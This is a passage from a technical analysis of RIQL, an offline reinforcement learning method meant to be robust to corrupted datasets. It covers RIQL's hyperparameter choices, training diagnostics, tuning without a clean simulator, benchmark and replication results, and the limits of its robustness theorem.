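| HalfCheetah | State | 5, 0.1, 0.1 | 5, 0.1, 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Action | 3, 0.25, 0.5 | 5, 0.1, 1 |
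| HalfCheetah | Reward | 5, 0.25, 3 | 5, 0.1, 1 |
| HalfCheetah | Next state | 5, 0.25, 3 | 5, 0.1, 1 |
| Walker2d | State | 5, 0.25, 0.1 | 5, 0.25, 1 |
| Walker2d | Action | 5, 0.1, 0.5 | 5, 0.1, 1 |
| Walker2d | Reward | 5, 0.1, 3 | 5, 0.1, 3 |
| Walker2d | Next state | 3, 0.25, 1 | 5, 0.25, 1 |
| Hopper | State | 3, 0.25, 0.1 | 5, 0.25, 1 |
| Hopper | Action | 5, 0.25, 0.1 | 5, 0.25, 1 |
| Hopper | Reward | 3, 0.25, 1 | 5, 0.25, 0.1 |
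| Hopper | Next state | 5, 0.5, 1 | 5, 0.5, 1 |

Yang and colleagues do not say how they chose these values. They very probably chose them by return in the clean simulator, since that is the only performance measure they describe and they discuss which settings gave the best results. They mention no separate validation data. For the AntMaze tests they also chose settings case by case, and one of these, δ = 0.05, is outside the grid they describe.

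Taking the best of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is, and IQL got no such boost because it had a single fixed setting of β and τ. Suppose all 24 combinations were equally good and scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10. An average over four seeds would have a standard error of 5, and the best of the 24 averages would be about 10 points too high. This bias arises only if the same runs were used both to choose the combination and to report its score, which is unclear from the paper. It can't explain the largest gains, such as the rise from 17.7 to 78.2 on Walker2d under random dynamics corruption.

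A user with suspect data may not be able to find settings that suit the corruption. Choosing a row in the table requires knowing which element is corrupted and whether the errors are random, and repeating the search requires the clean environment. The main scores therefore show what RIQL can achieve when its settings are well matched to the corruption.

The mixed-corruption tests are closer to the user's situation. Yang and colleagues varied one setting at a time on Hopper and Walker2d with all four elements corrupted, and found that K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1 gave the best or nearly the best results. K mattered more on Walker2d and α more on Hopper. This combination is a reasonable compromise, but it appears in only four rows of the table's adversarial-corruption column and none of the random-corruption column, so the published averages under random corruption do not measure how well it works.

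### Settings to start from

K = 5 is the easiest choice, since it appears in 20 of the 24 settings in the table and adds little running time. δ = 1 appears in 12 of the settings, did well under mixed corruption, and avoids the conflict over whether a small δ means more or less robustness. Using δ = 1 assumes that rewards are on a similar scale to those in the benchmark.

An α of 0.1 worked best under mixed corruption, but 0.25 appears in 13 of the 24 settings. With five critics, 0.25 also gives the lowest critic no weight, which makes runaway pessimism less likely. Both values are worth training, along with the median (α = 0.5), which would show whether the penalty helps at all. Training all three with two seeds each takes about 46 hours at the speed measured on Hopper.

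The README by Yang, Zhong and colleagues gives commands that name a corruption type, which make the released program corrupt the dataset, by default at c = 0.3 and ε = 1. Users whose own data may already be corrupted should leave out all the corruption options, as for a clean dataset. The example commands do not set K, α or δ, so users need to check which values the program uses.

### Warning signs during training

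Some failures show up in quantities that a user can compute without running the policy. The checks below follow from the algorithm's arithmetic, but Yang and colleagues did not test them as a way to choose settings.

Falling value estimates are the clearest sign that the quantile is too pessimistic. If genuine rewards lie between 0 and 12 and γ is 0.99, true values lie between 0 and 1,200, so an average critic estimate of −300 is too low to be correct. If the estimate keeps falling, the first remedy is a higher α. The reward limits for this check should come from knowledge of the task, because false rewards in the dataset would make them too wide.

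Heavy tails can show up in the kurtosis of a few thousand targets, but the critics' errors on individual records are more informative. A simple measure is the share of records whose error exceeds the Huber threshold. If almost none do, the loss behaves like squared error and offers no protection against heavy tails. If almost all do, it behaves like absolute error, which can slow learning. Both cases suggest that the threshold does not match the scale of the targets, but neither proves that the data are good or bad.

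The spread between the critics should settle during training. If it keeps growing along with the size of the values, the estimates may be diverging. If it is close to zero on nearly every record, the quantile almost equals the mean, and changing α will have little effect.

The concentration of the imitation weights shows how many records the policy is really copying. A useful measure is the effective number of records,

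n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each record in a batch. If all 256 weights are equal, n_eff is 256 and the policy is simply cloning. If one record has a weight of 100 and the other 255 have 0.33, n_eff is only 3.4. A few records then determine the update, and someone should look at them by hand. This is an efficient way to spend limited inspection time, since a false record with a high weight does the most direct damage to the policy.

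The policy's behaviour may be a further sign, since He and colleagues found that data corruption makes it heavy-tailed, but this finding alone does not show which of several settings is better.

It also helps to save the policy at several points in training. In Yang and colleagues' learning curves, some of the other algorithms reached good scores and then got worse as training continued, while RIQL was more stable. A user without a simulator would not see such a decline in the returns, but if the values or weights begin to drift late in training, an earlier copy may be better.

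### Choosing without the clean environment

These checks can rule out bad settings, but several settings may pass. Choosing among those using only recorded data is difficult, even when the data are clean. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that existing offline algorithms depend on undocumented online trials for tuning. This criticism applies to the whole field, including the baselines RIQL is compared with.

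The statistic that takes the least computation is the average value that the critics assign. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses it to tune a controller that decides how long buses should wait at stops. It trains policies with different settings on historical data and ranks them by the average critic value in the final training epoch. For RIQL, this statistic is misleading because α changes it directly. With five critics whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, moving α from 0.1 to 0.5 removes a penalty of about 0.09 per step. At γ = 0.99, the values can rise by about 9 without any improvement in the policy. Ranking by critic value would therefore tend to favour the least pessimistic setting, and it would also favour any setting that lets false rewards inflate the estimates.

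#### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from data that another policy collected. One family of methods, importance sampling, reweights each recorded trajectory by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it:

ρ = product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s),

where π_b is the behaviour policy. A deterministic policy almost never outputs exactly the recorded continuous action, so this calculation needs the Gaussian version of RIQL. Long episodes are a problem too. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the weight is about 21,000, and if it is 0.99, the weight is about 0.00004. A handful of trajectories then determines the result.

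Corruption makes this worse. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered 3% to 5% of the recorded states in a simulated HIV treatment task and produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of the optimal policy. In MountainCar, a simple control task, the error exceeded 100%. Their attacker knew the data, the policy and the evaluation method, so random faults should do less harm. But a high offline estimate still doesn't prove that a policy has survived deliberate tampering.

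They also compared five estimators. Weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights, was one of the two most robust. Its estimate is a weighted average of the recorded returns, so it always falls within their range. Per-decision importance sampling was less robust. It divides by the number of trajectories instead, so its estimate can fall outside that range. Neither estimator protects against false recorded returns.

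The main alternative, fitted Q evaluation, trains a new critic for each candidate policy with bootstrapped targets. It avoids the product of ratios but brings back the problem RIQL was meant to solve, because one false next state can distort many values. Fellows and colleagues report that it substantially overestimated values in several domains in earlier work by Paine and colleagues (2020), and that its own settings needed online tuning. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) treats the choice of evaluator as a research problem in itself.

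#### Learned models of the environment

Fellows and colleagues propose TOReL, a method that tunes offline algorithms, including IQL, without online trials. It learns several models of the environment from the dataset. It then trains the algorithm with each candidate setting, runs the resulting policies inside the learned models, and selects the setting with the highest predicted return. The predicted return is the median across simulated runs, so a few runs with unrealistic returns have little effect on it.

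TOReL tunes the models themselves by minimising the sum of their average prediction error and the variance between their predictions. If the error is much larger than the variance, the models agree with each other but are wrong. In tests by Fellows and colleagues, TOReL matched or beat selection by off-policy evaluation, and roughly matched or beat a tuner that used online trials.

Those results assume that every transition comes from one true environment. False next states break this assumption, and the harm from corrupted data depends on the kind of error. Random reward corruption may be tolerable, because a model that averages over many records learns roughly 0.7r at c = 0.3 and still ranks policies correctly. One-sided errors are more dangerous because the models all learn from the same false records, so they can all predict the same false effect and rank the policy that exploits it highest.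 False next states also raise the measured prediction error of even a perfect model, which makes the comparison of error and variance unreliable.

Splitting the data can remove part of this problem. The user trains the RIQL candidates on one half of the trajectories and the evaluation models on the other, then retrains with the best setting on all the trajectories. A random error that makes an action look good in one half is unlikely to recur in the other. But a miscalibrated sensor or a biased annotator affects both halves, so the split does not protect against them. In that case it is better to build the evaluation set from episodes that someone has checked by hand, even if there are only a few.

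If a rough simulator or a similar clean dataset exists, the user can add several plausible faults to it and test each setting against all of them. The best choice is then the setting with the strongest worst-case result. Because the real corruption type is unknown, this method works only as well as the guessed faults cover it.

#### A small number of real trials

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies the limit on how reliably any algorithm can identify the best policy when an adversary has altered part of the data. No offline method can exceed that limit, but even a few safe trials in the real system provide evidence that doesn't depend on the corrupted dataset. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of trials between evaluating candidate policies and training them further. Its method forecasts each candidate's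 performance from the trials so far and uses the forecasts to choose which policy to try next. This made better use of the trials than committing to one policy at the start or dividing them equally among the candidates.

A small evaluation budget can detect only large differences between policies. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 6.3. Two policies need to differ by about 18 points before the comparison is reasonably clear. Ten episodes are enough to notice that one setting has collapsed, but usually too few to choose between α = 0.1 and α = 0.25 when both work.

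## Where the defences help in tests, and where they do not

On benchmark data, researchers can run a trained policy in the clean environment and measure how much the corruption lowered its score. Yang and colleagues did this for RIQL and six other algorithms on the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with c = 0.3, ε = 1 and four random seeds. RIQL averaged 60.0 points to IQL's 43.6 under random corruption, and 56.2 to 33.1 under adversarial corruption. RIQL's settings varied with the type of corruption while IQL's stayed fixed, so a user who doesn't know how their data is corrupted would probably see a smaller gap.

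The gap also depends heavily on which element is false. Each figure in the table is an average over the three tasks.

| Corrupted element | Cloning, random | IQL, random | RIQL, random | Cloning, adversarial | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 22.9 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 25.7 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 11.6 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 23.8 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
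| Next state | 23.8 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 23.8 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

Settings with false next states account for 59% of RIQL's total gain over IQL under random corruption and 48% under adversarial corruption. In the other nine random-corruption settings, RIQL still averages 60.9 to IQL's 52.0.

Some of RIQL's lead may have nothing to do with corruption. Yang and colleagues report that RIQL fell 17.0% below its clean-data score under random corruption and 22.0% under adversarial corruption, while IQL fell 31.2% and 46.0%. If each percentage is the mean of twelve separate losses and both algorithms score about 44 on clean HalfCheetah data, then the clean scores on Walker2d and Hopper must be near 88 for RIQL and 76 for IQL. The random and adversarial results give almost the same estimates, which suggests that the assumptions are roughly right. RIQL would then lead by about 8 points on average across the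 three tasks on clean data. Even relative to each algorithm's own clean-data score, though, RIQL's losses are only about half of IQL's.

### False next states

With random dynamics corruption, which alters the recorded next states, RIQL scored 78.2 on Walker2d and 51.5 on Hopper, while IQL scored 17.7 and 1.3. With adversarial dynamics corruption, RIQL scored 60.6 and 65.7, while IQL scored −0.1 and 1.3. IQL did worse on average than plain cloning in both tests, so its value estimates were doing harm, and RIQL's defences made them useful again. On Hopper, RIQL still did much worse with random next states than with random rewards, where it scored 84.8.

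The HalfCheetah score rose much less, from 36.7 to 43.1 in the random test, because corrupted data had lowered IQL's score only a little there. The same was true in the other HalfCheetah settings. With random rewards, for example, IQL scored 42.3, close to the 44.2 that Kostrikov and colleagues reported for it on clean data, so RIQL could add only 1.3 points.

IQL's collapse also depends on the dataset. Yang and colleagues repeated the random tests on medium-expert data, where RIQL averaged 95.3 and IQL 81.5. With false next states, IQL still averaged 83.5, compared with 18.6 on medium-replay data, and RIQL raised that by only 13 points. RIQL's largest gain on medium-expert data was 31 points, under observation corruption. One possible reason is that only two kinds of policy produced the medium-expert data, so a false record has more similar records that contradict it. The large gains under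 dynamics corruption come from two tasks and one type of dataset, and a user with uniform, high-quality demonstrations should not expect improvements of 50 points.

Yang and colleagues also varied the rate of random corruption on Walker2d from 0 to 0.5. RIQL held up better than the other algorithms, especially when rewards or next states were corrupted. But random errors partly cancel, so these results don't show how much one-sided corruption RIQL can tolerate.

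### False observations

In the random tests, RIQL is weakest against observation corruption. On HalfCheetah it scored 27.3, while behaviour cloning scored 33.4 on the same data. On Walker2d it scored 28.4 and IQL scored 27.2, so the three defences together added almost nothing. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to an additional distribution shift. The policy trains partly on corrupted states but has to act in true ones. A record with a false state pairs an action with the wrong pose, and the Huber loss does not correct this because the error is in the critic's input as well as its target.

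The Decision Transformer handled random observation corruption better than RIQL. It scored 33.7 on HalfCheetah, 54.5 on Walker2d and 65.2 on Hopper, where RIQL scored 27.3, 28.4 and 62.4. It also faced a harder version of the test, in which the dataset stores each state only once. Yang and colleagues credit its access to history, since a model that sees several recent states does not depend on any single one. But with random action corruption it scored only 10.3 on Walker2d and 15.5 on Hopper, and its average over all twelve random settings was 46.0, below RIQL's 60.0. A sequence model is therefore a reasonable first choice for a user who is sure that only the observations are corrupted.

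Adversarial corruption of states was sometimes less harmful than random noise. On Walker2d, RIQL scored 70.0 when the attack chose the false states and 28.4 when they were random, while CQL scored 61.8 and 19.4. On Hopper, CQL scored 78.0 under the attack, compared with RIQL's 50.8. The attack targets EDAC's critics, so it may miss the false states that would hurt RIQL most. It may also shift similar states in similar directions, which would leave a pattern that a network can learn.

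More noise was not always more harmful. When Yang and colleagues doubled the scale of the random noise from ε = 1 to ε = 2, RIQL's score rose from 28.4 to 50.3 on Walker2d but fell from 62.4 to 55.8 on Hopper. A large shift may move a state outside the region the robot visits, where errors in what RIQL learns matter less, whereas a smaller shift puts it among genuine states. RIQL's settings may also have differed between the two tests. Either way, a single score at ε = 1 is not a reliable basis for predicting how RIQL will respond to a sensor fault of another size.

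### False actions

RIQL performs well when the actions contain random errors. At ε = 1 it scored 84.6 on Walker2d and 90.6 on Hopper, and at ε = 2 it scored 82.9 and 92.7. But EDAC scored higher on Hopper at ε = 1, with 100.8, and both EDAC (47.4) and MSG (52.0) beat RIQL (42.9) on HalfCheetah. EDAC and MSG failed in most other settings, so their advantage here is useful only to someone who knows that the states, rewards and next states are uncorrupted.

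With adversarial errors, however, RIQL's score fell from 66.1 at ε = 1 to 7.9 at ε = 2 on Walker2d, and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper. No algorithm did well on Walker2d at ε = 2. EDAC had the highest score, 9.2, and cloning scored 0.3.

The likely cause is the imitation step, because the policy outputs a weighted mean of the recorded actions. If 30% of the actions in similar states are shifted by two standard deviations in the same direction, an equally weighted mean shifts by 0.6 standard deviations, which may be enough to make a walking robot fall. The low ensemble quantile can counter this only if the critics disagree about the false actions.

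At ε = 2, double the earlier level, random noise raised RIQL's average on the eight Walker2d and Hopper settings from 70.5 to 71.6, but adversarial changes cut it from 66.0 to 46.6. IQL averaged 20.8 in the same adversarial test, and most of RIQL's lead came from the settings with false states, rewards and next states.

### Why false rewards often do little harm

Without any of RIQL's defences, IQL averaged 59.1 points with random rewards and 57.8 with flipped ones, partly because corruption at these settings shrinks the average reward without reversing it. Offline algorithms can also do well even when the rewards contain no useful information.

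Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its own negative. They trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms, including IQL and CQL. On many datasets the agents still learned good policies, and some did better than both behaviour cloning and the behaviour policy.

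Li and colleagues explain this by a combination of pessimism and the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm avoids actions whose consequences the dataset does not show. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximise the return under the recorded rewards, subject to never leaving the states and actions that the dataset covers.

The tendency to stay inside the data has been called a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour if staying inside the data for a long time requires good behaviour. In Hopper, for example, an episode stops when the robot falls. Long recordings therefore come from robots that stayed upright, and a policy that tends to stay in familiar states has to keep the robot upright, whatever rewards it was trained on.

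One small example is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings end early if the agent touches the lava, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three kinds of wrong reward, while behaviour cloning failed because it copied the poor recordings along with the good ones.

IQL has no explicit pessimism, but Li and colleagues found that it sometimes performed well with wrong rewards and was more robust to them than CQL. Its formulas suggest why wrong rewards need not ruin its performance. If every reward is zero, the correct value of every action is zero, so all advantages are zero too and the weighted imitation becomes plain cloning. IQL should then do about as well as the recorded behaviour, which can be very good if experts produced the data.

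A high RIQL score after reward corruption is evidence of a successful defence only if RIQL would do badly with useless rewards. On medium-expert Walker2d data with random rewards, cloning scored 97.9, IQL 110.7 and RIQL 112.7. Rewards mattered so little here that these scores are almost no evidence of whether the Huber loss helps.

The medium-replay data are a better test of whether an algorithm learns from the rewards. Li and colleagues found that long recordings are a weaker sign of good behaviour in the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay data, because many different policies produced the data. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length is no sign of good behaviour. With wrong rewards, the algorithms generally did worse on the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay data than with the true rewards, and on HalfCheetah they mostly did no better than cloning. RIQL's average of 70.5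 with random rewards, compared with 23.8 for cloning, therefore suggests that it was still learning from the rewards. IQL's average of 59.1 suggests the same, and is probably due more to the 70% of rewards that remained true than to the survival instinct.

Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones, and they propose a measure of how much a dataset helps without useful rewards:

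estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_min).

J* is the best achievable return, and J_min is the lowest of the three returns after training with zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100, the estimate is 5 when J_min is 80 and 1.25 when J_min is 20. A paper that claims robustness to reward corruption could report this estimate for each dataset. Yang and colleagues do not, although they cite the survival-instinct results as a reason for making their random rewards as large as 30.

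Modest errors in a dataset's rewards may not matter much if trained operators recorded the data and stopped anything dangerous. But Li and colleagues warn that the bias in the data can also favour the wrong behaviour, and then even correct rewards may not lead to the right one. They also found that a more varied dataset can make an algorithm more sensitive to bad rewards, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most diverse data possible.

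### Mazes with rare rewards

Reward corruption can do great damage when rewards are sparse, as in AntMaze. Yang and colleagues tested four medium and large mazes with random corruption at c = 0.2, and reduced the noise scale to 0.3 for states and next states because the algorithms were more sensitive there. RIQL averaged 34.5, IQL 19.4 and CQL 5.2, while cloning, the Decision Transformer and EDAC all scored zero.

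| Corrupted element | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| State | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| Action | 49.0 | 47.8 |
| Reward | 5.6 | 33.0 |
| Next state | 18.1 | 36.6 |

In the maze tasks, false rewards reduced IQL's score to 5.6, although IQL had kept most of its score in the locomotion tasks. A walking robot receives a useful reward at every step, so many good records surround each bad one. In a maze, the only informative reward is at the goal, and large random rewards elsewhere can easily obscure it. RIQL's advantage was therefore largest in the test with false rewards. With false actions, its average was about a point below IQL's.

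Corruption is not the only reason these scores are low. Yang and colleagues kept their usual τ and β, and both IQL and RIQL might have done better with the higher values that Kostrikov and colleagues chose for AntMaze. The AntMaze results also lack clean-data scores, so they show that RIQL is ahead but not how much the corruption lowered the scores.

### Several faults at once

A real dataset may contain false states, actions, rewards and next states at the same time. Yang and colleagues found that RIQL clearly outperformed the other algorithms in tests of this mixed corruption at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Later tests at a rate of 0.3 were less encouraging.

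*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* includes new runs with all four elements corrupted at c = 0.3 and ε = 1. RIQL averaged 20.3 over random and adversarial corruption, IQL 18.3 and cloning 16.0. RIQL scored lower than IQL in two of the six settings, random corruption on Hopper and adversarial corruption on Walker2d. If corruption affects each element independently, only 24% of the transitions (0.7⁴) remain intact, which may leave too few good neighbours to outweigh a bad one.

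Xu and Chen also ran IQL and RIQL on mixed corruption at a rate of 0.3, with three seeds and the settings from the original code. They corrupted states, actions and rewards, but not next states. With random corruption, IQL averaged 34.2 and RIQL 34.4 over the three tasks. With adversarial corruption, IQL averaged 13.8 and RIQL 33.2. Much of that difference comes from Hopper, where IQL scored 16.3 and RIQL 60.4.

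The random result fits the separate tests, because RIQL was strongest against false next states and Xu and Chen left them out. But the other paper's tests included them, and the gain under random corruption was still only 2.5 points, so their absence can't fully explain the result. RIQL's strong results against one fault at a time therefore don't carry over to a dataset with many faults at once. A user who suspects several serious faults should work on repairing or removing records before relying on the training algorithm.

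### Repeating the original tests

He and colleagues retrained both algorithms on the same twelve random settings before testing their own method. They used five seeds and two million training steps instead of three million. The table compares their offline averages with those of Yang and colleagues.

| Corrupted element | IQL, original | IQL, repeated | RIQL, original | RIQL, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
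| State | 33.5 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 43.4 |
| Action | 63.3 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 68.4 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 58.1 | 70.5 | 66.1 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 17.6 | 57.6 | 55.5 |
| All four | 43.6 | 44.5 | 60.0 | 58.4 |

The repeated runs closely match the original results in both their overall averages and their main finding. False next states account for 68% of RIQL's total gain in the repeated runs. The gain under action corruption falls from 9.4 points to 1.4, so that part of the original result looks less secure.

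The original results and the repetition agree much less in individual settings than on average. With random observation corruption, IQL scored 27.2 on Walker2d in the original and 8.7 in the repetition, while on Hopper it scored 52.0 and 75.8. With false actions on Hopper, Yang and colleagues found RIQL ahead of IQL by 90.6 to 76.3, but He and colleagues found IQL ahead by 93.4 to 75.9.

Xu and Chen also repeated the observation tests. With random corruption, RIQL showed no gain, scoring 33.5 to IQL's 34.7. With adversarial corruption, RIQL led by 43.2 to 31.1, a smaller lead than the original 52.2 to 34.4. Together, the three sets of runs support a benefit against adversarial observation corruption but leave the benefit against random corruption in doubt.

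For corruption of one element at a time, *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* lists IQL and RIQL scores identical to those of Yang and colleagues, including the spread between seeds, so it adds no independent evidence about those two algorithms. Its scores for the version of MSG with uncertainty weighting are different. On Walker2d with random action corruption, that algorithm scored 61.2 in the tests of Yang and colleagues and 31.5 in the later paper. A difference of 10 or 20 points between scores from different papers in a single setting is therefore weak evidence that one algorithm is better.

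### The spread between training runs

Variation between seeds also matters when comparing scores within a single paper. On Hopper with random rewards, Yang and colleagues report 84.8 ± 13.1 for RIQL and 69.7 ± 18.8 for IQL. If the second number in each pair is the standard deviation over four seeds, the gap of 15.1 points has a standard error of about 11.5, and chance could easily explain it. On Walker2d with random next states, RIQL scores 78.2 ± 1.8 and IQL scores 17.7 ± 7.3. The gap of 60.5 points has a standard error of about 3.8, so it is almost certainly real.

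An average can also hide a failed run. RIQL scored 92.6 ± 38.9 on medium-expert Hopper data with random action corruption. Three runs near 115 and one near 25 would give almost exactly this result. People who train a policy for use usually deploy one run, so a one-in-four chance of failure would matter more to them than the average. Under adversarial dynamics corruption, where RIQL's average gain is largest, the spread is about 21 points on both Walker2d and Hopper. Training several seeds and comparing their outputs on recorded states is a sensible precaution, although agreement does not prove that the outputs are right.

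### A narrow range of tasks

The locomotion tests use three simulated robots with similar physics, and AntMaze adds a fourth that has to navigate. The 2024 paper on variational Bayesian learning later widened the range a little with a lane-following task in CARLA, a driving simulator. It reports that its own method did best on this task when all four elements were corrupted at random.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) uses a different benchmark, OGBench, with one cube task and one large maze. It replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its own method did best at every level on the cube task. In the maze, the ReBRAC algorithm was ahead at 20% and 30% but fell behind at 40%. This fault differs from the action corruption in the RIQL tests. If the simulated robot carried out the random actions, every record is still true, and the test measures tolerance of clumsy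 behaviour rather than false records.

All of these results come from simulators. Yang and colleagues did not experiment with human ratings of a language model's answers or with recordings from physical robots or patients.

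## What the guarantees prove, and where they fail

A proof covers every fault that meets its assumptions, whereas simulator scores cover only the faults that have been tested. Yang and colleagues support their method with two proofs, one that bounds the harm corrupted data can do to IQL and one that concerns the Huber loss. The benchmark tests violate the assumptions of both, and other theoretical work shows that some of the missing protection is impossible for any offline algorithm to provide.

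### The robustness theorem for IQL

The theorem compares the policy that IQL learns from clean data, π_IQL, with the one it learns from the corrupted dataset, π̃_IQL. It bounds the difference between their expected returns in the true environment:

V(π_IQL) − V(π̃_IQL) ≤ √(2M) · R/(1 − γ)² · (√D₁ + √D₂) + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

N is the number of transitions and R is the largest possible reward. The first term on the right comes from imperfect imitation and the second from corruption.

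The cumulative corruption ζ adds up the damage over all transitions:

ζ = Σ (2ζᵢ + log ζ'ᵢ)

The term ζᵢ accounts for false rewards and next states. It is the largest change that corruption can make to the expected value of r + V(s') for transition i, where V can be any function with values between 0 and R/(1 − γ). (The paper omits the γ in front of V, which makes almost no difference at γ = 0.99.) The term ζ'ᵢ accounts for false states and actions. It bounds the ratio, in either direction, between how often an action occurs in state sᵢ in the dataset and how often the behaviour policy would choose it. The guarantee uses the logarithm of ζ'ᵢ, so a ratio of 1,000 adds only 6.9.

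The coverage constant M is an upper bound on the ratio of how often a policy visits any state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. M is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the policy's visits and the data have the same distribution.

D₁ and D₂ are imitation errors, which measure how far the policy network is from the target policy that IQL trains it to imitate. The target is the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(β × advantage) and the results rescaled to sum to one. D₁ is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the target and the network's policy on clean data. D₂ is the same quantity on corrupted data. Yang and colleagues expect both to shrink as the dataset grows.

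### How the proof works

Let π_E be the target policy on clean data and π̃_E the target policy on corrupted data. The proof splits the total loss into the gap between π_IQL and π_E, the gap between π_E and π̃_E, and the gap between π̃_E and π̃_IQL. Corruption causes the second gap, which the proof bounds in four steps.

1. The performance difference lemma expresses the gap between two policies' returns as 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of one policy's actions, measured with the other's values. No value exceeds R/(1 − γ), so the gap between the targets is at most R/(1 − γ)² times the average total difference in their action probabilities.
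2. Pinsker's inequality bounds that total difference by √(2 × KL divergence).
3. The coverage assumption replaces an average over the states that the policy visits with an average over the dataset, at the cost of a factor M.
4. The ratio π̃_E(a|s)/π_E(a|s) depends on how much corruption changed the action frequencies, by a factor of at most ζ'ᵢ, and the exponential weights, by at most exp(βζᵢ). Each factor enters twice, because the rescaling also changes. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore at most 2 log ζ'ᵢ + 2βζᵢ.

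Yang and colleagues set β = 1 and combine these steps to get the corruption term. The same first three steps apply to the imitation gaps.

The printed proof has two small flaws. First, it applies the factor M to log ratios that can be negative, where the inequality need not hold. Bounding the ratios first and changing the average afterwards fixes this without altering the result. Second, the proof also works with ζᵢ in place of 2ζᵢ in the definition of ζ, so the published bound is up to √2 times looser than necessary.

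### The bound in numbers

The bound can be far larger than any possible gap. With rewards between 0 and 1 (R = 1) and γ = 0.99, every policy's value lies between 0 and 100, so no gap can exceed 100. The factor 2R/(1 − γ)² is 20,000. In a deterministic simulator, replacing a next state makes ζᵢ equal to 100, because some function V assigns 0 to the true next state and 100 to the false one. If 30% of next states are false, ζ/N is 0.3 × 2 × 100 = 60. Even with the most favourable coverage (M = 1) and perfect imitation, the bound is then 20,000 × √60, or about 155,000.

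| Problem in the data or the imitation | ζ/N | Bound on the lost return |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of next states replaced | 60 | 155,000 |
| 30% of rewards changed by 1 | 0.6 | 15,500 |
| One next state in 402,000 replaced | 0.0005 | 446 |
| No corruption, D₁ = D₂ = 0.0001 | 0 | 283 |

The Hopper dataset has 402,000 transitions, so a single false next state makes the bound useless. The bound of 155,000 rises to about 268,000 at β = 3, the value used in the experiments. Removing the unnecessary factor of √2 would lower the 155,000 only to 110,000. Part of the looseness comes from Pinsker's inequality. Action probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so the first step of the proof alone gives a bound of 20,000.

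The definition of ζᵢ also treats every false next state alike, because V may be any function. Moving one joint angle by a thousandth counts as much as replacing the whole state. Yang and colleagues connect the theorem to their experiments by arguing that heavy-tailed targets increase ζᵢ. But ζᵢ does not depend on the values the network learns, so heavy tails in those values can't change it.

The bound is useless for explaining IQL's scores, but that doesn't mean IQL fails. The theorem does show that the corruption term shrinks to zero if ζ grows more slowly than N. Yang and colleagues call this condition mild, and it fits a sensor that broke for one day and then worked for years. But with a constant corruption rate, which all the benchmark tests use, ζ grows in proportion to N, and the bound stays at 155,000 however large the dataset becomes. Even if the number of false next states in a corrupted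 HalfCheetah dataset stayed at 60,600, N would have to reach about 485 billion before the bound fell to 100.

### What the theorem assumes away

The theorem assumes that IQL has found the optimal value function, V*, and uses V* in both target policies. A false record can then distort the weights of actions in its own state, but it can't change the values of earlier states. In the earlier three-state chain, B's false next state raised A's value from 8.1 to 40.5, but under the theorem's assumption A's value would have stayed at 8.1. The theorem therefore leaves out the most damaging effect of false next states, the spread of errors to earlier states, which probably explains why IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper in that test.

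Yang and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that, with unlimited data, IQL's values approach the best value the recorded actions support as τ approaches 1. The Huber loss is supposed to preserve this result when targets have heavy tails. But the theorem behind the result concerns IQL, which uses squared error, and the experiments use τ = 0.7.

The theorem also needs finite sets of states and actions, because ζ'ᵢ and M both depend on counts in the dataset. In continuous data, hardly any state occurs twice. The recorded action then has a frequency of 1 in its state and every other action has a frequency of 0, so ζ'ᵢ is infinite even if no data is corrupted. M is infinite too, since a policy will visit states that don't exactly match any in the dataset.

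Chance alone can make the bound large, even in a small finite problem. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses each of two actions half the time, and a state's ten records contain one action seven times and the other three times. The larger ratio is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and its logarithm is 0.51. If every state had such a split, the bound would be about 14,300 even with no false records. Without observation and action corruption, log ζ'ᵢ is exactly zero only when the recorded frequencies match the behaviour policy, although Yang and colleagues say it is zero whenever there is no such corruption.

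The theorem also fits the Gaussian version of IQL better than the deterministic policy used in the main experiments. The KL divergence is infinite if the network gives zero probability to an action that the target sometimes takes, and a deterministic policy does this whenever the target is not itself deterministic. D₁ and D₂ are then infinite.

### The Huber lemma

The second proof concerns one update of the critic with the value network held fixed. Yang and colleagues assume that each recorded target equals the correct expected target plus noise:

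r + γV(s') = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')] + noise

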